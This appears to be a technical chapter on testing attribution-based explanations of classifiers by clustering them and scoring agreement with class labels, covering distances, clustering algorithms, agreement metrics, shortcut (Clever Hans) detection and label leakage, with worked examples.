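Taking the absolute values of attributions removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it, leaving only how much each feature mattered. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) discarded the signs and divided each vector by its total, so that each value became a feature's share of the total.

They tried this on artificial data with two classes and two features. Only feature A indicated the class in half of the points, and only feature B did in the other half. Both classes were equally common in each half. Clustering the explanations of 2,000 test points gave one group of 953, whose typical explanation assigned 93% of the importance to A, and one of 1,047, whose typical explanation assigned 95% to B. These clusters correctly separate the points by which feature the network relied on, but they would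 show almost no agreement with the class labels. Signed attributions for one fixed class could also have separated the classes, because a low value of A is evidence for one class and a high value is evidence for the other.

It therefore usually makes sense to keep the signs for the clustering test. Plain gradients on images are an exception, and *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* uses absolute values for them. The sign of a pixel's gradient shows whether brightening the pixel would raise the score. That can depend on whether the object is lighter or darker than its background, which may have nothing to do with its class.

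Scaling each vector to the same length removes differences due to the model's confidence. The vectors $(3, 1, -2)$ and $(1.5, 0.5, -1)$ raise the "failing" score by 2 and by 1, but they become identical when divided by their lengths. This is useful for checking whether two predictions were made for the same reasons. Without scaling, the algorithm may separate confident predictions of failure from borderline ones instead of separating failing machines from sound ones. But scaling also enlarges explanations that are close to zero. A vector such as $(0.01, -0.02, 0.01)$ may consist mostly of sampling error, yet after scaling it counts as much as any other.

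*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) divides each attribution vector by its root mean square instead of its length:

$$a \leftarrow \frac{a}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i^2}}$$

One of its reasons is that the root mean square does not grow with the number of features $d$. In the clustering test, all vectors have the same number of features, so the two kinds of scaling differ only by the constant factor $\sqrt{d}$ and give the same clusters.

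It is usually a mistake to scale each feature's attributions to equal variance, although this is common with raw data. Attributions already share the units of the model's output, and rescaling them would give a feature that the model barely uses as much influence on the clusters as the one that determines most predictions.

### Distance

Euclidean distance depends on both the size and the direction of the vectors. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, depends only on direction. The choice overlaps with scaling, because for vectors of length 1

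$$\|a - b\|^2 = 2\,(1 - \cos(a, b))$$

Scaling every vector to length 1 and then using Euclidean distance therefore ranks all pairs exactly as cosine distance does.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared rankings of features instead. One of their two measures, a weighted Kendall distance, adds a penalty for every pair of features that two explanations put in opposite order. The penalty is the product of both features' shares in both explanations. This can give odd results when two features are nearly tied. The explanations $(0.51, 0.49)$ and $(0.49, 0.51)$ are almost the same but have a distance of 0.062. The explanations $(0.90, 0.10)$ and $(0.49, 0.51)$ are much less similar but have a distance of only 0.022, while $(0.90, 0.10)$ and $(0.51, 0.49)$ have a distance of zero because their order is the same. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the measure as a proper distance metric, but these three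 vectors violate the triangle inequality, since the two smaller distances add up to less than 0.062. Rank distances therefore suit cases where the order of the features matters most and near-ties are rare.

Euclidean distance is less reliable on long vectors because many small, irrelevant entries add up. In *SUBPLEX*, Chan and colleagues (2020) added between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of random numbers between 0 and 0.5 to attributions that fell into two clear groups, and the accuracy of k-means fell drastically. If two vectors differ by 1 on each of two informative features, those features contribute 2 to the squared distance. A thousand noise columns add about 42, with a standard deviation between pairs of about 1.6, which is nearly as large as the real difference.

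Chan and colleagues found that k-means became faster and much more robust when they first applied principal component analysis, which replaces the original columns with a few combinations of them along which the vectors vary most. This works when the differences between groups are larger than the noise, but it can discard a feature that distinguishes two classes by a small amount.

### Features that do not line up

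All of these distances compare two vectors entry by entry. In a table of sensor readings, the first entry always refers to the same feature, such as temperature, but in photographs the same pixel may show a wing in one image and the sky in the next.

Suppose an image has four pixels and a classifier detects a stroke two pixels wide. The attributions are $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ if the stroke is on the left and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ if it is on the right. The Euclidean distance between these explanations is 2, although the classifier's reason is the same in both cases. Each is closer to an explanation of all zeros, at a distance of 1.41.

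In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) trained three models on 20,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on another 5,000. A convolutional network, which can recognise a stroke wherever it appears, was 98% accurate, compared with 96% for XGBoost and 80% for a single decision tree. But the SHAP vectors for XGBoost clustered by digit, while those for the convolutional network formed distinct clusters only for 5, 7, 8 and 9 and left the other digits in one mass. Lin and Fukuyama put this down to strokes falling on different pixels in different images.

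That explanation is plausible, but there may be others. SHAP values for neural networks generally have to be estimated by sampling, which may also have made the network's vectors noisier. Lin and Fukuyama judged the clusters from two-dimensional UMAP maps, and they warn that UMAP can create false clusters. Either way, a low score on images is weak evidence against an attribution method, and comparing models by this test would be wrong without checking that their features line up.

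One solution is to attribute the prediction to internal units of the network that respond to a part of an object wherever it appears. In *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) did this for photographs of birds. For each image, they condensed thousands of heat maps, one per neuron, into ten. They then described each of the ten by its similarity to the neurons' maps and clustered these descriptions. Two heat maps that mark a white wing patch can then fall into the same cluster even if the birds face different ways. However, clustering such descriptions would no longer test the pixel attributions themselves.

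### The clustering algorithm and the number of clusters

K-means is fast, but it handles clusters of very different sizes badly, as Hsu, Frusque and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers* (2025). Suppose 96 attributions are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and another 4 are at 15. Separating the small group leaves a sum of squared distances of about 820. Cutting the large group in half and adding the 4 points to its upper half leaves only about 410, so k-means would return the second solution and miss the small group. Sampling equal numbers of points from each predicted class reduces this problem. Hsu and colleagues suggest Gaussian mixture models, which allow clusters to differ in size and density.

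K-means also needs starting centres. These can be chosen without the labels, either through several random starts or with the k-means++ rule, which favours centres that are far apart. Honegger instead starts from the class averages, which brings the labels into the clustering.

K-medoids uses an actual data point as the centre of each cluster and works with any distance, including the rank distances above. HDBSCAN, which Lin and Fukuyama use, groups points in dense regions without being given the number of clusters, and excludes stray points as noise. The researcher needs to report how many points HDBSCAN excluded, because the agreement score for the remaining points can be much better than the score for all points.

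For the other algorithms, the simplest choice is to use as many clusters as there are classes. Each cluster can then be matched with one class, but this assumes that the model has only one kind of reason for predicting each class. Lin and Fukuyama (2025) simulated three classes, one of which was likely whenever the first two features had opposite signs. Either feature could be the positive one, and the SHAP vectors formed four clusters. An algorithm limited to three clusters would have to merge two of these groups, and it might merge two from different classes.

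Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) provide a less artificial case in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They looked for circuits, the parts of a language model that account for its behaviour on a task, and compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant in only 43 pairs.

There are ways to choose the number of clusters without looking at the labels. Hsu and colleagues plot the spread within clusters against the number of clusters and look for an elbow, the point after which more clusters bring little improvement. Ibrahim and colleagues use the silhouette score. If $a$ is a point's average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the point's score is

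$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the best number of clusters is the one with the highest average. Neither method guarantees a single right answer. When Lin and Fukuyama clustered their simulated data more finely, one of the four groups split in two because of a feature with little influence on the predictions.

Reporting the agreement between clusters and class labels for a range of numbers of clusters is more informative than reporting it for only one. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) does this with $R^2$, the measure that Lundberg and Lee used.

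### True or predicted labels

Attributions explain what the model did, so the main comparison should be with the predicted labels. Suppose there are two classes of 50 points each, the model misclassifies 5 points from each class, and the clusters match its predictions perfectly. Every agreement score with the predicted labels is then 1, but only 90 of the 100 points are in the cluster for their true class, even though nothing is wrong with the explanations.

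True labels are still useful for examining the model's mistakes. If the attributions for misclassified points fall into the cluster for their true class, the explanations may look sensible, but they do not account for the errors.

### Scoring the agreement

Suppose 100 points fall into two clusters as follows.

| | Class A | Class B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Cluster 2 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
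| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Purity is the share of points that belong to the most common class in their cluster. If $n_{kc}$ is the number of points in cluster $k$ with class $c$, and $n$ is the number of points in all,

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \max_c n_{kc} = \frac{50 + 30}{100} = 0.80$$

This sounds good, but putting all 100 points into one cluster would already give 0.60.

Jaccard similarity gives each class a separate score, after the class has been matched with a cluster. Class A and cluster 1 share 50 of the 70 points that belong to either, which gives 0.71. Class B and cluster 2 share 30 of 50, which gives 0.60.

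Homogeneity measures how much the clusters reduce uncertainty about the class. It uses entropy, which is zero when all points have the same label and highest when all labels are equally common:

$$H(C) = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\log_2\frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad H(C \mid K) = -\sum_{k,c} \frac{n_{kc}}{n}\log_2\frac{n_{kc}}{n_k}$$

$C$ stands for the classes and $K$ for the clusters, while $n_c$ and $n_k$ are their sizes. Homogeneity is then

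$$h = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid K)}{H(C)} = 1 - \frac{0.715}{0.971} = 0.26$$

Hsu and colleagues treat homogeneity and purity as the same thing, but here one is 0.26 and the other 0.80.

The completeness of a clustering asks the reverse question, whether the members of a class are all in the same cluster. It has nothing to do with the completeness of attributions. The formula swaps the two roles:

$$c = 1 - \frac{H(K \mid C)}{H(K)}$$

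In this example it is also 0.26, because the table is symmetric. The V-measure combines the two scores as $2hc/(h + c)$.

The adjusted Rand index looks at pairs of points. The 100 points form 4,950 pairs. Of these, 1,750 are in the same cluster and the same class, and 1,600 are in different clusters and different classes. The plain Rand index $RI$ is the share of pairs on which clusters and classes agree, which is $3{,}350 / 4{,}950 = 0.677$. Assigning the points at random to clusters of the same sizes would give 0.500 on average. The adjusted index subtracts this chance level and rescales the result so that perfect agreement is still 1:

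$$ARI = \frac{RI - E[RI]}{1 - E[RI]} = \frac{0.677 - 0.500}{1 - 0.500} = 0.35$$

The correction for chance matters most when there are many clusters. The next table compares the example with groupings that ignore the attributions, and gives the average score for the random ones.

| Clustering of the 100 points | Purity | Homogeneity | Completeness | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
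| The two clusters above | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 25 random groups of four | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 50 random pairs | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 100 single points | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |

Purity rises to 1 as the number of clusters grows, simply because smaller clusters are more likely to contain only one class. Grouping the points into random pairs gives almost as high a purity as the real clusters and nearly twice the homogeneity. The V-measure does not fully solve the problem, since it is 0.255 for 100 single-point clusters and 0.264 for the real ones. Only the adjusted Rand index gives all the uninformative groupings a score of zero, so it is the best single number to report.

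The adjusted Rand index can also fall well below 1 when every cluster is pure. If three classes make up 25%, 25% and 50% of the data and the largest splits into two equal clusters, the index is only about 0.71. Homogeneity is 1 and completeness is 0.75 in this case, and high homogeneity with lower completeness shows that the loss comes from splitting a class. Large classes also contribute most of the pairs the index compares, so rare classes need their own Jaccard similarities.

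### What to report

Someone who wants to repeat the test needs to know:

- the model, its training settings and its accuracy on the points used
- how many points there were in each class, how they were sampled, and whether the model had trained on them
- the attribution method and its settings, including the reference input or background data, the number of samples and the random seed
- the target output, and whether it was a raw score, a probability or a difference of scores
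- whether the attributions kept their signs, and any scaling of vectors or features
- any reduction of dimensions before clustering
- the distance measure
- the clustering algorithm, its linkage or starting centres, and the number of restarts
- the number of clusters and how it was chosen, with results for other numbers
- how many points the algorithm left out as noise, and how the score treats them
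- whether the labels were true or predicted, and how clusters were matched with classes
- the full table of clusters against classes, from which readers can compute any agreement score
- the results of any controls
- which of these choices were made after seeing a score

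## When agreement with class labels is evidence of a good explanation

Suppose a researcher has run the clustering test carefully and the clusters match the predicted labels almost perfectly. This is evidence of good explanations only so far as faithful attributions are more likely than unfaithful ones to produce such a match. Bayes' rule states the relation exactly:

$$\frac{P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{unfaithful})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}$$

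Suppose the researcher initially gives the attributions a 50% chance of being faithful and expects faithful attributions to match the labels 80% of the time. If unfaithful attributions would match only 10% of the time, a match raises the probability of faithfulness to 89%. If they would match 70% of the time, a match with the same score raises it only to 53%. A failed match lowers the probability to 18% in the first case and to 40% in the second.

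These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but a researcher can often tell what would make the two probabilities closer or further apart. The common mistake is to consider only whether faithful explanations would produce a match. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) treats a network's hidden neurons as reasons and describes each input by how strongly it activates them. It argues that if this account is correct, inputs with similar descriptions should typically have the same label, so different labels should form separate clusters. A plot of 4,096 test inputs with ten labels shows single-label clusters. But a network that classifies accurately is likely to separate the classes somewhere in its hidden layers, whatever its neurons stand for, so we would expect much the same plot under rival accounts of the neurons. The paper's premise also implies only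 that each cluster should contain one label, so a label could still occupy several clusters.

### What has to hold

Faithful attributions form one cluster per class only if the model relies on features that members of a class share and other classes lack. Models that perform equally well can differ in this. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compared networks that distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people by their brain scans. The networks performed comparably and their heat maps all came from the same attribution method, but only one network's heat maps clustered by diagnosis. That network's training was guided by relevance scores, and its heat maps were warped, which presumably aligned the same brain regions across scans. The other networks may have used features found in some members of both groups, in which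 case their heat maps could be faithful even though they didn't cluster by diagnosis.

The labels must also describe what the model does. Predicted labels do this by definition, and true labels do it approximately if the model is accurate. Other labels, such as those for a feature that the researcher thinks the model should use, can disagree with faithful attributions.

Agreement between clusters and class labels is weak evidence of a good explanation if the raw inputs already cluster by class. Suppose temperature and vibration always rise together, so that failing machines read (3, 3) and healthy ones (0, 0), and a model's output is simply the temperature. Its exact attributions are (3, 0) and (0, 0). A method that mixed up the two sensors would return (0, 3) and (0, 0). Both sets of attributions match the classes perfectly, but so do the raw readings. Gradient times input multiplies by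 a feature's value, and integrated gradients multiplies by its distance from the reference input, so clusters in the data can carry over into the attributions even when the other factor is wrong. Running the same clustering on the raw inputs shows how much the attributions could improve the match.

The test must also be one that a bad explanation can fail. Completeness can prevent this for class labels, as it did for $R^2$ in the comparison of SHAP with Saabas. If a two-class model predicts "failing" whenever one score exceeds a threshold, the sum of the attributions for that score determines the predicted class, however the method divides the credit. Label leakage, where class information reaches the vectors without coming from correctly identified features, can also let a bad explanation pass. It helps to work out the score of a specific bad attribution, such as one that gives a single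 feature all the credit, before looking at the real ones.

### A false attribution that beats the exact one

This calculation can be done by hand for a very small model that computes $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and classifies an input as positive if the result is above 0.5. The data consist of three equally large groups, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the model classifies the last two as positive. Because the model is linear, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all return the input values themselves when (0, 0) is the reference input. The false attribution assigns the whole output to $x_1$.

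| Input | Predicted label | Exact attribution | False attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | negative | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | positive | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | positive | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

K-means with two clusters has to put two of the three groups together. Joining two groups of $n$ points each that are $d$ apart adds $nd^2/2$ to the sum of squared distances. The negatives are at distance 1 from either positive group, so joining them to one adds $n/2$. The two positive groups are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so joining them adds $n$. K-means therefore puts the negatives with one of the positive groups, and Ward and single linkage do the same.

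At best, two thirds of the points are then in the right cluster. Purity is also 2/3, exactly what a single cluster containing everything would get. The adjusted Rand index is slightly better than chance. For large groups, clusters and classes agree on 5/9 of all pairs, and random clusters of the same sizes would agree on 41/81, so

$$ARI = \frac{5/9 - 41/81}{1 - 41/81} = 0.10$$

The false attribution produces only two distinct vectors, one for each class, so it scores 100% on purity and 1 on the adjusted Rand index. It also satisfies completeness. In this setup, a perfect match with the class labels is evidence against faithfulness, because the exact attributions cannot produce one.

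With three clusters, each group of exact attributions gets its own cluster, so homogeneity rises to 1, but the adjusted Rand index is still only 0.57 because the positive class is split. The exact attributions no longer score as if they were nearly worthless, but the false attribution still gets a perfect score. Changing an input can show that it is false, because if $x_2$ drops from 1 to 0 in the third group, the output also drops from 1 to 0, even though the false attribution for $x_2$ is zero.

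The same thing happens in the toy network from the first section. A hot machine with readings (3, 0, 0) and a vibrating one with readings (0, 3, 0) both get a "failing" score of 5. Their Shapley values are (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), while an average machine gets zeros. Two explanations of equal length that attribute the score to entirely different features are always $\sqrt{2}$ times as far from each other as from zero. Classes with several routes are therefore at risk whenever the other class lies close to the reference input, and safer when the other class lies far from it. If the negatives in the small example were at (−1, −1), they would be 2.24 from either positive group, and k-means would separate the two classes.

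### What a low score can mean

A score may be low because the model reaches the same class in several ways, because the model makes errors, because the clustering algorithm misses groups that exist, or because the attributions are bad. Model errors are the quickest of these to check. If the score is clearly higher with predicted labels than with true labels, it was low partly because of the model's errors.

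Predicted labels may not remove the whole effect, because a model can rely on unusual features when it makes mistakes. *Cluster Paths* (2025) shows four attributions for each of four photographs from a hair-colour classifier. On the two photographs that the network classified correctly, the attributions mostly highlight hair. On the two that it got wrong, all the methods highlight eyes, noses and mouths. Four images are weak evidence, but if the pattern is common, the errors would form their own cluster and lower the agreement even with predicted labels. Repeating the test without the misclassified points would show whether this happens.

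The researcher can look for several routes by raising the number of clusters. If homogeneity rises well above the level for random groups of the same sizes, the classes are splitting into nearly pure subgroups. The average attributions of these subgroups should then point to different features. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which a small decision tree predicts a disease from a patient's age and the share of relatives who have it. The paper measures a feature's importance by how small a change in that feature would reverse the prediction. The tree has two classes but three patterns of feature importance. Both features matter for young patients with a strong family history, only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with little family history, and neither matters much for older patients.

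There is good evidence that clustering algorithms can miss real groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained image classifiers on data where an irrelevant feature, the shortcut, usually accompanied one class. They then clustered the attributions within each class to find the images that contained the shortcut. Each image in their simplest dataset shows a small square on a plain background. The square's brightness defines the class, and the background's brightness is the shortcut. In one version, each class has 490 images with the usual background and 10 with the other kind.

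On two-dimensional maps of these attributions, groups drawn by hand matched the true backgrounds almost perfectly. K-means, hierarchical clustering and HDBSCAN did badly on the same attributions, and only DBSCAN, a density-based method related to HDBSCAN, occasionally gave acceptable results. Delzer and Bender suspect that the algorithms could not handle the extreme difference in group sizes. The person drawing the groups had the advantage of knowing what to look for, but the match still shows that the attributions contained the information needed to separate the backgrounds.

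A less subjective check is to train a simple classifier, such as nearest neighbours, on half of the attribution vectors to predict the labels, and test it on the other half. In the example with three groups, it would classify the exact attributions perfectly, although k-means with two clusters could not. If the classifier succeeds where clustering fails, the low clustering score comes from the shape of the groups or from the algorithm. Passing this check does not show that the attributions are faithful, because the false attribution would pass too.

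Bad attributions are the hardest cause to establish. Attributions estimated by sampling may simply be noisy, which the researcher can test by increasing the number of samples and repeating the run with other random seeds. Meng and colleagues compare the clusters from $t$ runs by averaging their adjusted Rand index with the first run:

$$S = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=2}^{t} ARI(\text{run } 1, \text{run } i)$$

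The sum has only $t - 1$ terms but is divided by $t$, so ten identical runs would score 0.9. Dividing by $t - 1$ would be clearer. Clusters can also be unstable when the attributions are not noisy. In the example with three groups, k-means with two clusters can join the negatives to either positive group equally well. The adjusted Rand index between two runs that join them differently is only 0.10, although the attributions are exact. The false attribution gives the same clusters every time, and so do the exact attributions when k-means uses three clusters.

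Even a low score that survives all these checks does not prove that the attributions are at fault. Delzer and Bender found that readable heat maps of face photographs did not necessarily cluster well, while heat maps of the squares often did despite their lower visual quality. They concluded that success depended mainly on whether the patterns were consistent within a group and distinct between groups. A faithful method will produce such patterns only if the model's reasons are also consistent within groups and distinct between them. Confirming that the attributions are at fault therefore requires a test that does not depend on clusters, such as removing the features they mark as important.

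### Clusters within a class

When a class splits into several clusters, the split may be more useful than agreement with the labels. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis, a method for finding such splits. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions, and researchers use the name for models that get the right answer from an irrelevant clue.

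The method begins with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the model's output backwards through its layers. Each unit divides the amount it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the attributions of all pixels sum to the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed these heat maps for the images of one class, shrank them to 20 by 20 cells, and linked each one to its nearest neighbours. If $W$ is the table of link strengths and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each heat map's total link strength, the groups show up in the eigenvalues of

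$$L = D - W$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Four heat maps that form two linked pairs, with links of strength 1, have eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes these to about 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The second eigenvalue is no longer zero, but the large jump after it, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$ that allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

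They applied the method to two models that recognise 20 kinds of object in photographs: a deep neural network and an older type of classifier that summarises small patches of the image in a Fisher vector. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precisions of 81.60% and 80.45%. The Fisher vector model's heat maps for horses fell into four clusters. One was for horses with riders, and another was for hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two were for a source tag, a small piece of text in the corner of photographs from one website, with one cluster for upright photographs and one for wide ones. About a fifth of the horse images had the tag.

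The raw horse photographs formed only one cluster, and so did the neural network's heat maps. The clusters therefore reflected something about the Fisher vector model that was not obvious from the data. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed by editing images that this model relied on the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the model no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

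Manual inspection of heat maps had already revealed the tag, so finding it again was mainly a check on the method. The second discovery was one that manual inspection had missed, even though it covered all 20 classes. The neural network needed square images, and the software filled in the missing strips by repeating the border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this often produced plain blue strips, and one cluster consisted of images that the network recognised partly by these strips. Every other way of making the images square lowered the "aeroplane" score, and strips of random noise lowered it most.

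Lapuschkin and colleagues also looked for important features without heat maps, by checking which horse images each model recognised best. Both models did better on images with hurdles, which suggested that both relied on the hurdles. According to the heat maps, only the Fisher vector model did, while the neural network responded to the horses and riders, whom photographers had often captured from the front in mid-jump. Attributions can therefore distinguish between explanations that fit the same performance figures, although here there were no edited images to confirm the difference.

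A faithful explanation of the Fisher vector model would lose points in the clustering test for splitting the horses into four clusters. The four clusters don't correspond to four reasons either, because the two tag clusters reflect the same reason in differently shaped photographs. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method by scoring how well the clusters within each class separate and using the scores to rank classes by how suspicious they are. A class that splits cleanly would count as a failure in the clustering test, but in this method it is a reason to examine the model.

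Later work suggests that such splits are harder to find and interpret than the horse example implies. In Delzer and Bender's study, spectral relevance analysis worked consistently only for the squares, and getting usable results on other datasets took a lot of tuning. It failed completely on photographs of faces where the class was blond hair and the shortcut was gender, and the images often grouped by background colour instead. In tissue images from two hospitals, the shortcut was a colour cast, but some heat maps grouped by a black bar that covered part of the picture. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so the model may have used it, but Delzer and Bender did not investigate whether it did.

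Clusters that are too inaccurate for automatic labelling can still be a good start for an investigation. In another of Delzer and Bender's datasets, the class was whether a person was smiling and the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark. Only 10 of the 500 images of people who were not smiling had a strong watermark. Their analysis put 30 images in that group, including 6 of the 10 that belonged there. Only 20% of the 30 were correct, but someone checking them by hand would find strong watermarks ten times as often as in the class as a whole.

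A single cluster can also mix sensible features with a shortcut. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, clustered a network's activations for different parts of bird photographs. One cluster contained heads, tails, long feathers and eyes, but also a watermark. The same could happen with attributions, so it is worth looking at many members of a cluster before naming it.

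Kondapaneni and colleagues tried to make the naming more objective in their study of bird photographs. For each of five species, they used 60 photographs and marked the pixels of two to four features that an identification guide describes as distinctive. They then compared these regions with the heat maps in each cluster, using the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of pixels. For each species, one or two clusters matched the guide well. One matched the white wing stripes of the Bohemian waxwing, and another the yellow belly of the cedar waxwing. Other clusters matched features that the guide mentions but nobody had marked, such as the white wing bars of the white-throated sparrow.

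One of these later matches is less convincing. To explain a cluster for the cedar waxwing, Kondapaneni and colleagues cite the guide's remark that the birds often perch at the tips of thin branches. If the cluster marks the branches, it is more like the source tag than the yellow belly, because it would fail on a waxwing photographed anywhere else. The guide's description makes the cluster plausible without making the branch a good reason for the prediction.

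Poor matches are also ambiguous. The guide treats the waxwing's two white wing stripes as one feature, but the heat maps separated them. For the white-crowned sparrow, the heat maps combined the orange beak with the striped crown, which the guide lists separately. Both differences lower the Jaccard similarity even if the heat maps mark all the right pixels. As Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, a network trained only on species names does not have to divide a bird into the same parts as an ornithologist would. So although a good match can help to name a cluster, a poor one is not evidence that the attributions are wrong.

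## How labels get into attributions, and the controls that show it

A clustering score can be high even when the attributions give high values to the wrong features, because class information can also reach the vectors through the sum of the attributions, the choice of which class to explain, or the pattern of features that an explanation selects. Controls can show how much of a score comes from this leakage.

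### The prediction is in the sum

Under completeness, the prediction can be recovered from the sum of an attribution vector. Take $f(x) = x_1 x_2$, where each input is 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the class is positive when $f = 1$. One input on its own gives no information about the product, so the first feature added changes the expected output by 0 and the second changes it by $f$. Averaging over both orders gives each feature a Shapley value of $f/2$. Integrated gradients from the reference input (0, 0) gives the same values.

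| Input | Class | Shapley values | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | positive | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | positive | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | negative | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | negative | (−0.5, −0.5) | (1, −1) |

The Shapley values form only two distinct vectors, one for each class, so the clusters match the classes perfectly. But both entries of each vector are just half the output, $(f/2, f/2)$. Giving $x_1$ all the credit, $(f, 0)$, would also score 100%, and so would the absurd $(3f, -2f)$.

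The gradient $(x_2, x_1)$ is also exact, and it correctly shows that the effect of raising one input depends on the sign of the other. Its four vectors are the corners of a square. The best k-means solution pairs neighbouring corners, and each pair has one positive and one negative example, so the gradient scores 50%, the chance level. Ranking the methods by this score would only show which ones produce attributions that contain the output.

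How far the sum alone pushes two vectors apart depends on the number of features $d$. If the sums of $a$ and $b$ differ by $s$, then

$$\|a - b\| \ge \frac{|s|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A difference of 10 guarantees a distance of at least 7.1 with two features, but only 0.36 with the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. This leakage is therefore most serious for tables with few columns. It is also serious for methods that concentrate the credit on a few features, because the distance can then be close to $s$. Methods without completeness can also leak. In the product example, gradient times input gives $(f, f)$.

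### The class chosen for explanation

Most attribution methods explain the score of a class that the user chooses. If the choice differs from point to point, the attribution vectors can contain information about the chosen class, as they did when the toy network's pressure attribution changed sign with the target output. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls such methods class-dependent and includes LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM among them. It shows that if the user explains the true label, a few features can appear to predict that label better than all the features together.

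Their proof uses a label that is 1 with probability $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, where $x_1$ is anywhere between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ is always 0.5. The explanation shows only the feature that makes the true label look more likely. Suppose $x_1 = 0.2$, so the label is 1 with probability 0.35. If the label is 0, the explanation shows $x_1$, and the probability of 0 stays at 0.65. If the label is 1, the explanation shows $x_2$, and the probability of 1 rises from 0.35 to 0.5. The label's average log-likelihood improves from −0.65 to −0.52, even though the explanation leaves out one of the two features. They also give a medical example, in which a patient's chance of readmission is 55% given the whole discharge note but appears to be 80% if the explanation drops "denies" from "denies chest pain".

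Explaining the predicted class avoids this problem for the true label. The prediction depends only on the input, so the explanation can't contain more information about the true label than the input does. Jethani and colleagues prove that, on average, such explanations don't leak the true label. But the clustering test should normally use predicted labels, and the proof doesn't rule out leakage of those, because an explanation of the predicted class can directly contain the predicted label.

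Their alternative is to explain the probabilities of all classes at once, which they call a distribution-aware method. Their version of SHAP, SHAP-KL, values a set of features $S$ by how close it brings the class probabilities to their final values:

$$v(S) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_S)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. A feature gets credit for bringing them closer, whichever class is more probable. Suppose a model for the product example gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. With one feature or none, the probability is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.37, so each feature gets 0.18 on all four inputs. These values correctly reflect that the features matter equally, but the vectors are identical, so clustering them can't recover the classes. When classes are equally common, SHAP-KL vectors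 can match the labels only if the model uses different features for different classes or predicts some classes with more certainty than others.

Jethani and colleagues tested ten methods on three clinical tasks: predicting a heart conduction fault from electrocardiograms, diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and readmission within 30 days from discharge notes. For each prediction, they kept only the top-ranked features and measured the label's log-likelihood with a second model, trained on randomly masked inputs. On all three tasks, when the true label was explained, many of the seven class-dependent methods yielded a higher log-likelihood with part of the input than with all of it.

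SHAP-KL and a faster variant generally did not exceed the full-input level. Each rose slightly above it on one task, which must be due to errors in the second model, since these methods cannot leak the label on average. The class-dependent methods exceeded the full-input level by more, so leakage is the more likely explanation for most of their excess.

The case for switching to SHAP-KL is weaker when SHAP explains the predicted class. SHAP-KL's log-likelihood, averaged over all proportions of features kept, was clearly better than SHAP's on the electrocardiograms (−0.073 against −0.097). The two were practically equal on the photographs (−1.596 and −1.598) and on the notes (−0.618 and −0.615).

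According to the paper, class-dependent methods remain useful when the user explains the same class for every point, for example to find which parts of molecules help to stop a bacterium from growing. Explaining the same class throughout is also safest for the clustering test, because the choice of class then carries no information about individual points. However, the sum of the attributions can still reveal the prediction.

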